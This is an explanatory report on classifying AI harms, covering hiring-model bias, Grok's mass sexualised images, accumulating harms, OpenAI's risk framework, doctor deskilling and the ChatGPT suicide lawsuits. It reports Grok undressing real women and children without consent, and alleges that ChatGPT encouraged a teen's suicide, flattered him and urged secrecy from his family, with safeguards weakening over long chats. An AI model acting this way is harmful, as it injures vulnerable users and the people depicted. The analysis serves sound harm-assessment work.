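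Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated a sample by hand for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors on the multiple-choice tests. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors in all three datasets, even when they came from different companies. An employer that switches to a more accurate model may therefore make more of the same mistakes as its competitors.

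The researchers then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have chosen the same quarter. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

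Even a small overlap in whom the models reject can greatly raise the chance that an applicant is turned down everywhere. If the ten employers in the example use ten different models, each still rejects 30% of applicants overall. But if all ten models reject the same 10% of applicants and otherwise decide independently, the chance of being turned down by every employer is about 10%, almost all of it because of the overlap.

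A shared model can also benefit some applicants. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues had 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs. On average, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the same people received many offers and could choose between them. This average excludes everyone who got no job. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to all 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. With a shared model, that person was only about twice as likely to get one, which helps people who have little time to apply.

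If firms will fill their vacancies anyway, a shared model mostly changes who goes without a job rather than how many people do. The harm is greatest when a model keeps rejecting suitable people for reasons unrelated to the work. In the simulations, firms also did worse with one randomly chosen shared model than with a mix of models, because they were less likely to hire the best applicants.

The newest models in these hiring simulations dated from 2024, but the 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues offers some more recent evidence. The nine models that favoured Black applicants came from eight companies in the United States and China, so changing suppliers may not change the direction of a bias, though the models would not necessarily reject the same people.

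According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from the same firm, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. These are allegations. Employers that use the same software may set it up differently, so a researcher would need to follow applicants from one employer to the next to find out how often these employers reject the same people.

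### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis. Grok's account on X posted the results publicly. The requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Three organisations estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual or showed people in few clothes.

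| Organisation | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

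The estimates differ partly because the organisations used different definitions. The Center's definition would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. None of the organisations measured how many of the people pictured had consented.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center scaled this up to 23,338 across the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over those 11 days. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 through chance alone, even if the Center judged every child's age correctly. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher share, 2%, for people who looked 18 or younger. But that figure includes 18-year-olds and covers all the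 images, not only the sexualised ones.

These are counts of images, and nobody has published a reliable count of the people in them. The two numbers can be very different. Conger and colleagues mention an older website that at its peak hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, about 11 videos per person.

Each real person whom Grok undressed without their consent suffered an individual harm. The victims included actresses, politicians and ordinary users, among them a schoolgirl whose selfie Grok turned into a picture of her in a bikini. Deleting a post didn't always end the harm. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images from deleted posts remained available at their direct web addresses.

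The images also harmed women as a group. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. In hiring, a screening model treats two applicants differently because of their names, but Grok may have undressed men just as readily when asked. Most of the disparity could come from the users, who chose whose photographs to alter. If so, training Grok to treat men and women equally would do little to reduce the harm to women.

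Society is probably harmed too. Even if X compensated everyone in the images, other women would still have reason to keep their photographs off the site or to stay out of public arguments there. The published counts don't show how many women did this, so a classifier should record the harm as plausible but unmeasured.

The risk lay mainly in the application. Other tools could already make such images, but Grok made it easy and published the results on a large social network. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. X later stopped the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. These restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The model also contributed, because a developer can train a model to refuse such requests. According to The News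 International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users told it the people in them hadn't consented.

Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open when updated on 14 October. By then the regulator had narrowed the investigation to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, because X had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age.

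The European Commission was still investigating in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the site. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

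## Deciding whether a harm is immediate or builds up slowly

A sexualised picture made with Grok could humiliate the woman in it within minutes of appearing on X, and copies could go on humiliating her for years. Calling that harm "immediate" describes when it began, but not how long it lasts or whether it took one event or many to cause it. These three things vary independently, so anyone classifying a harm should record each of them.

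| Harm | Begins | Lasts | Contributions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recipe app's bad advice gives a cook food poisoning | Within hours | A day or two | One |
| Someone posts a sexual deepfake of a real person | Within minutes | Possibly years | One |
| A doctor trusts an AI tool and misses a growth that becomes cancer | Years later | Possibly for life | One |
| A doctor who relies on AI gets worse at working without it | Over weeks or months | Unknown, since practice may restore the skill | Many |

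An immediate harm follows soon after a single event and is traceable to it. An accumulating harm becomes serious only through many small contributions. The missed growth fits neither category, because it comes from one mistake but takes years to cause harm. A better label for it is "delayed harm from a single event". Many contributions can also end in a sudden harm, as when weeks of conversations with a chatbot come before an act of self-harm.

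A harm accumulates if removing any one contribution would leave it about the same. A doctor whose skill declines over hundreds of AI-assisted examinations would be about as skilled without any one of them, so this harm builds up slowly. The harm from a deepfake is immediate because it would not exist without the deepfake.

### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose a transcription tool adds f false allergies to a hospital's records each month, and staff correct a share d of those already there. If the records contain H false allergies at the start of a month, the number at the end is:

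H × (1 − d) + f

The total stops changing when the number corrected, d × H, equals the number added, f, so it levels off at H = f ÷ d. The table shows what happens if the tool adds 100 false allergies a month to records that had none.

| Share corrected each month | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years | Total settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 718 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
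| 1% | 100 | 1,136 | 7,006 | 10,000 |

After one month the three hospitals look identical, although one will eventually have 50 times as many errors as another. A one-month trial could measure f accurately without showing the extent of the eventual harm.

Small additions can build up to a large total when little of the harm fades. A better tool that added only 10 false allergies a month would eventually leave 1,000 in the records of a hospital that corrected 1% of them each month, five times as many as the worse tool leaves in a hospital that corrects half. If the hospital that corrects 1% stopped using the tool, half the errors would still be there almost six years later. If nothing fades, the total rises for as long as the additions continue, which is roughly what happens with carbon dioxide emissions.

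In the model, d stays the same however large the problem gets. But if staff have limited time for corrections, a higher error rate can turn a stable total into one that keeps growing. Suppose staff correct 10% of the false allergies each month, up to a maximum of 80. If the tool adds 70 a month, the total still levels off at 700. If it adds 100, the staff reach their limit and the total then grows by 20 every month.

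### Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a whole society could pass a limit of this kind. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse.

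Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. In it, deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and democracies have adopted mass surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

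Immediate and slowly building catastrophes both end abruptly, so the speed of the final event can't distinguish them. If a fake video started a bank run that brought down an already fragile economy, investigators writing an incident report would probably name the video as the cause. Someone classifying the harm would also have to ask whether the same video would have done much damage ten years earlier.

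The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how likely such a collapse is. The main question is whether societies repair the damage between disruptions. If they repair a steady share of it, harm levels off, as it does in the simple model. Accumulative risk requires the damage to also weaken society's ability to make repairs, as happens when hospital staff run out of time. This is plausible in some cases. For example, a government that has lost public trust may find it harder to raise money for people who have lost their jobs. But Kasirzadeh's examples of small faults spreading through a system come largely from financial markets and electricity grids, and don't measure AI's effects on society. If hospitals, banks and power companies were recovering from disruptions faster each year, the hypothesis would look weaker.

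*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also lists sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks. According to Chin, leading AI companies typically base their tests of dangerous abilities on sudden loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons such as pathogens, a list that does not include gradual loss of control.

### OpenAI's rule for which risks to track

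OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, where "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

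Because of the word "or", this last criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and fixable. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could be impossible to remedy. The criterion also measures speed from the moment the outcome occurs, so even the collapse Kasirzadeh describes might count as instantaneous, although it would take decades to develop.

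Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its new criteria, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but didn't specify which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories.

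There are good reasons to leave slow harms out of the framework, which helps OpenAI decide whether a model is safe to release. Tests that take a few weeks can't measure an effect that takes years. If a harm is slow and fixable, the company can watch for it and respond, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for dangers such as biological weapons. A single company also can't restore public trust or rebuild a profession by changing one model.

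The argument against this is that a fixable harm may not get fixed in time. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Companies face the same dilemma and also have a commercial reason to wait. Judging each model separately makes it easier to overlook slow harms. Suppose a company holds back any model that it expects to cause more than 1,000 cases of some lasting harm. It could still release 20 models that each cause 100 cases, for a total of 2,000.

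The criterion is therefore a reasonable way to choose which dangers should block a release, but a poor guide to which harms matter most. Slow harms need a different check, in which the company keeps measuring after release and sets in advance the level at which it has to act. The EU's code of practice is more flexible. As Chin summarizes it, the factors for selecting risks include speed, irreversibility and compounding effects.

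OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, does cover harmful manipulation, including election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework sets risk levels for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. Its numerical example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so a thousand deaths after a thousand separate conversations would not fit that example.

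The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* still appears to be current as of early December 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further, but the changes it described concern the monitoring, alignment and security of powerful models rather than slow harms. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

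### Whether doctors lose skill when AI helps them

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the tool marks possible growths on the screen. It isn't generative AI, but it raises the same question about what happens to people's skills when software does part of their work.

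After the clinics introduced the tool, they used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the tool in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change so that doctors could get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

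Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they pulled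 the camera out.

The results with the tool on also suggest that something else was happening. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same group had without AI a few months earlier. Chance could explain this gap. If it is real, either the doctors lost more skill than the tool could make up for, or a change in patients or workload lowered detection with or without the tool.

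Much of the fall came from the five women in the study, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Unusually high rates often drop back towards the average without any particular cause, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the large falls at the clinics that started with the highest rates.

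Whether the tool appears to help depends on the baseline. The share of patients found to have adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher in examinations with AI than in those without it during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in examinations before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of such tools, because doctors in the comparison group had already lost some skill. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether each trial's comparison doctors had used AI.

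A longer study found no such decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 4,712 colonoscopies that 53 doctors performed over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors whose detection rates were already at least 25% continued to improve when they worked without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill. But the study wasn't randomised, and doctors who improved with practice might have improved more if they had never used the tool.

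Loss of skill is therefore a plausible accumulating harm, though the evidence is mixed. Whether it harms patients is a separate question, and any extra cancers would take years to appear. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest effect.

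### AI tutors and chatbot companions

Students could also learn less if AI does too much of their work for them. Three randomised trials from 2026 measured how AI tutors affect learning, with very different results.

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, as Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would move an average student ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. Stronger students gained most.
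- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor. The gains were similar to those without the tutor, which students seldom used.
- At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. They compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors. An average student would fall to about the 36th percentile.

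These results don't necessarily conflict. The students differed in age, and in Sierra Leone teachers led the sessions. Students in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor, so that result mostly measures the effect of offering a tutor rather than of using one. A classifier should record the lower university grades as a harm of that particular use and not of AI tutors in general.

None of these figures measures what students will remember a year later. A tutor that gives away answers could raise marks on this week's exercises but leave students less prepared for next year's course. A tutor could also slow students down at first but teach them more later. To find out, researchers would have to test both groups again, without AI, after the tutoring had stopped.

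Loneliness is harder to study because people choose how much they talk to a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

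People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to spend less time with other people. Voice seemed to help more than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones.

The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so it can show whether voice has a different effect from text, but not whether heavy use causes loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely overall. Four weeks is too short to show what years of use would do.

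### Disinformation and public trust

NIST's example of a slow harm is disinformation that erodes trust in public institutions. Researchers have measured some steps that could lead to this erosion, though mostly over short periods. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing.

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fabricated video of Barack Obama. The video left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. This suggests that fakes can reduce trust even when few people believe them. But the experiment measured trust straight after the video, not how long the effect lasted, so it gives some idea of f in the accumulation model but can't be used to estimate d.

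*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) measured how long a helpful change of mind lasts. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. The effect hadn't faded two months later. If false beliefs from a chatbot lasted as long, small effects could add up, but beliefs based on true arguments may last longer because people keep meeting evidence that supports them.

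Long-term polls don't establish that generative AI has reduced public trust either. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, before generative AI was in wide use. A further fall since then could be a continuation of that trend. A long-term effect is plausible, but a classification should not present it as an observed harm.

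### Study designs that can detect a slow harm

A study has to last long enough for the harm to become large compared with chance variation. Suppose doctors' unassisted detection rate starts at 28%, and using an AI tool lowers it by half a percentage point each month. After three months it has fallen by 1.5 points, and researchers would need about 14,000 examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. After a year it has fallen by 6 points, and about 800 in each group would be enough. A small, short trial that finds "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence against slow harm. Its confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large an effect the trial could have missed.

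Short trials can also exaggerate a harm, because people often work badly with a new tool for a few weeks and then adapt. Repeated measurements would show whether the harm is growing, levelling off or fading.

A longer study without a comparison group can still mislead, because more things change over a year than over a month. In the Polish case, researchers could have followed similar clinics without AI over the same winter. If detection in those clinics had fallen by 4 points, the tool would account for only about 2 points of the 6-point fall. An organisation that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can choose the order at random and compare the places that have it with those still waiting.

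Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This removes differences between doctors, but if skill recovers slowly, a doctor who starts with AI may still be out of practice in the period without it, and the two periods will look more alike than they should. To reduce this effect, researchers can leave a gap between the periods. Testing the doctors several times during the gap would also show how quickly the skill returns, which would give an estimate of d.

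Randomising individuals works less well for studying public trust, because someone who never uses AI still lives among people who do. Researchers can compare regions that adopt a tool at different times, but news and fake videos cross regional borders, which makes any effect look smaller than it is. Once nearly every clinic, school or newsroom uses AI, researchers will struggle to find a comparison group. They therefore need to take measurements before a tool arrives, even if nobody yet suspects it will do harm.

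## Worked case: a chatbot that recommends self-harm

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in California that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing it. Much of the evidence is disputed, so anyone classifying this harm has to distinguish answers based on allegations from those based on measurements.

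### What the families and states allege

According to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over several months. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, including its memory, humanlike manner and tendency to flatter. They also allege, as Fortune (2025) reported, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation.

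According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company said he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

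Both sides' numbers could be right. If each referral was in reply to a different flagged message, a little over a quarter of the flagged messages received one. But a referral in one reply doesn't cancel out encouragement in another, so we can't determine from the number of referrals whether the conversations as a whole did harm.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent on it. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8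 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep working with experts and the states (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June, and British Columbia in September.

The states' main claim is about misleading the public, so they could win it without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A ruling in their favour would be weaker evidence of harm than it might seem.

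The families' cases do depend on causation. California's courts first combined 12 of them, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 there were 33 before one judge in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families and OpenAI disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In an earlier suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims go ahead, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI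 Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes, but that decision didn't establish that the claims were true.

### How many people are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The paper also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

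OpenAI's figure is a count of people in distress. Some of them would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT, some may have felt better after using it, and some may have felt worse. The figure doesn't show how many people are in each group, because it includes no outcomes and no baseline.

According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the Raines' lawyers, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. Altman seems to have taken a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week, because about a tenth of the world used ChatGPT. That calculation would give almost the same result whether ChatGPT had caused hundreds of deaths or prevented them.

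The 1.2 million is also uncertain as a count of distress. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the system finds 80% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 of the rest. If it flags 0.15% of users overall, about 1 million people are planning suicide. If it wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000, the number is about 500,000. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI may have corrected for its own, but a difference in error rate that would be negligible in most measurements can halve this estimate.

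OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer percentage. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. The old percentage would make that about 1.35 million people a week, but it could have changed as different people started using ChatGPT.

### How chatbots answer people who may be suicidal

Early tests used single questions. In a study by the research organisation RAND, clinicians rated the risk of 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, and researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers concluded in August 2025 that the chatbots needed "further refinement", according to Fortune (2025).

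Real users don't always ask a direct question. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test in which users hinted at suicide only through details that take cultural knowledge to recognise. GPT-4o mini mentioned suicide risk in 5.6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Even GPT-5 missed most of the hints, though newer models may catch more.

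The length of a conversation has two opposite effects. In another study that the November paper reviews, chatbots became more likely to acknowledge the risk after a user had disclosed it several times, as one would expect with more evidence. But 14% of the responses still encouraged the user to keep talking to the chatbot. A long conversation also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and its safeguards may weaken along the way. When the Raines sued, OpenAI said that after many messages ChatGPT could eventually give an answer that went against its safeguards, even if it had pointed the person to help at first.

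Longer conversations can go wrong more often because they contain more replies, any of which could be harmful, or because the chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation continues. Counting the conversations that went wrong doesn't distinguish these causes, so testers should compare the share of replies that are harmful early and late in conversations. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful at both the tenth message and the two-hundredth, the safeguards are holding. If the rate rises to one in 50 by the two-hundredth, they are weakening.

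Three test projects from 2026 use a language model to play the person in distress. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) simulated 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and ten characters written by clinicians. The characters differed in age, background, level of risk and how openly they talked about that risk. Clinicians and four language models rated the conversations on the same form, which let the researchers check the automatic ratings against the human ones. Every conversation ended with a reply from the chatbot, so it could respond even if the character revealed the risk only at the end.

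*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used 20-turn conversations to test companion chatbots, which are built to act as a friend or partner. A chatbot counts as having "recognised" the risk if it responds with suitable seriousness in at least 60% of the turns that show risk and doesn't completely miss a turn about a plan or an attempt. The standard for "partially recognised" is much lower. A chatbot that recognises the risk in 3 of 20 such turns and misses it in the other 17 barely qualifies, even if one of the 17 describes a plan. Results listed as "partially recognised" could therefore include some very dangerous conversations.

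*K-Bench* (2026) reports that clinicians rating the same transcripts agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for self-harm and 89.4% across the benchmark's items on the chatbot's behavior. The automatic judge was more consistent with the clinicians' joint scores than the clinicians were with one another. It is therefore an inexpensive way to apply their standard, but its agreement with them isn't evidence that the standard predicts which conversations hurt people.

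The project's developers also checked whether their simulated patients resembled real people, using 50 real conversations. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated patients with no risk. It doesn't show whether the simulated suicidal patients write like real ones. Most tests are also much shorter than the conversations in the lawsuits. The Raines' lawyers say Adam was having 300 chats a day with ChatGPT by April 2025, while one companion-chatbot test had 20 turns.

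### Separating the causes

As with the invented crisis chat, the harm depends partly on how the chatbot is used. Adam Raine's early chats were about schoolwork, where a tendency to agree does little damage, but he later wrote that life was meaningless, and agreeing with that could do more harm.

The model matters too. OpenAI had clinicians compare answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and they judged 52% fewer of GPT-5's answers undesirable. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agreeing less with users. OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users about two weeks after Adam died, so that update can't have contributed to his death. His parents allege, however, that earlier versions also flattered him.

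Several other causes lie in the application:

- Memory lets a chatbot bring up intimate details from earlier conversations, which can make it feel like a friend. The same memory could help it notice that a person has been getting worse for weeks.
- A companion persona gives the model a reason to stay in character when it should step out of it and suggest help. A deployer can write a persona into the instructions, but one can also develop during a conversation. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death.
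- Without a reliable age check, an application can't give a child different treatment from an adult. The states point out that OpenAI rated its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up, and they accuse it of doing too little to find out which users were children.
- The detection system may react too weakly. OpenAI found that it sometimes failed to block content because the system had underestimated how serious the content was.

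A company's behaviour rules for its chatbot are harder to classify. The Raines allege that OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when it replaced this rule with one to keep the conversation going but not encourage self-harm. They allege that OpenAI weakened the rule again in February 2025, telling the model to take extra care in risky situations. Such rules belong to the model if the company trains it to follow them, and to the application if the company only adds them to the chatbot's instructions. The distinction matters less in practice for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer and can change both the model and the application. It matters more to a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model, because that company gets the developer's training but has to provide its own age checks.

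The last group of causes lies with users and their circumstances. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A person with nobody else to talk to may rely on it more, and a teenager may have less experience judging advice. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness, heavy users tended to be lonelier, though the trial couldn't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Classifying these as causes in the use doesn't blame the user. A safety test with contented adults won't find the problem, because it leaves these circumstances out.

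### Which fix answers which cause

OpenAI has changed both the model and the application since the Raines sued. In October 2025 it reported that 91% of GPT-5's answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide passed its automatic tests, up from 77% for the previous version. The failure rate therefore fell by about three fifths, from 23% to 9%, which is close to the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated in real conversations. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. In a separate set of long, difficult conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable.

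Retraining the model can't help if the warning signs are in an earlier conversation and the application doesn't pass them to the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In tests of suicide and self-harm conversations, safe responses improved by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so if 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also trained the model to use this context, so the results reflect changes to both the model and the application.

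| Cause | Where it lies | Fix | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model agrees with or encourages dangerous ideas | Model | Retrain it | Clinicians judged 52% fewer of GPT-5's answers undesirable than GPT-4o's |
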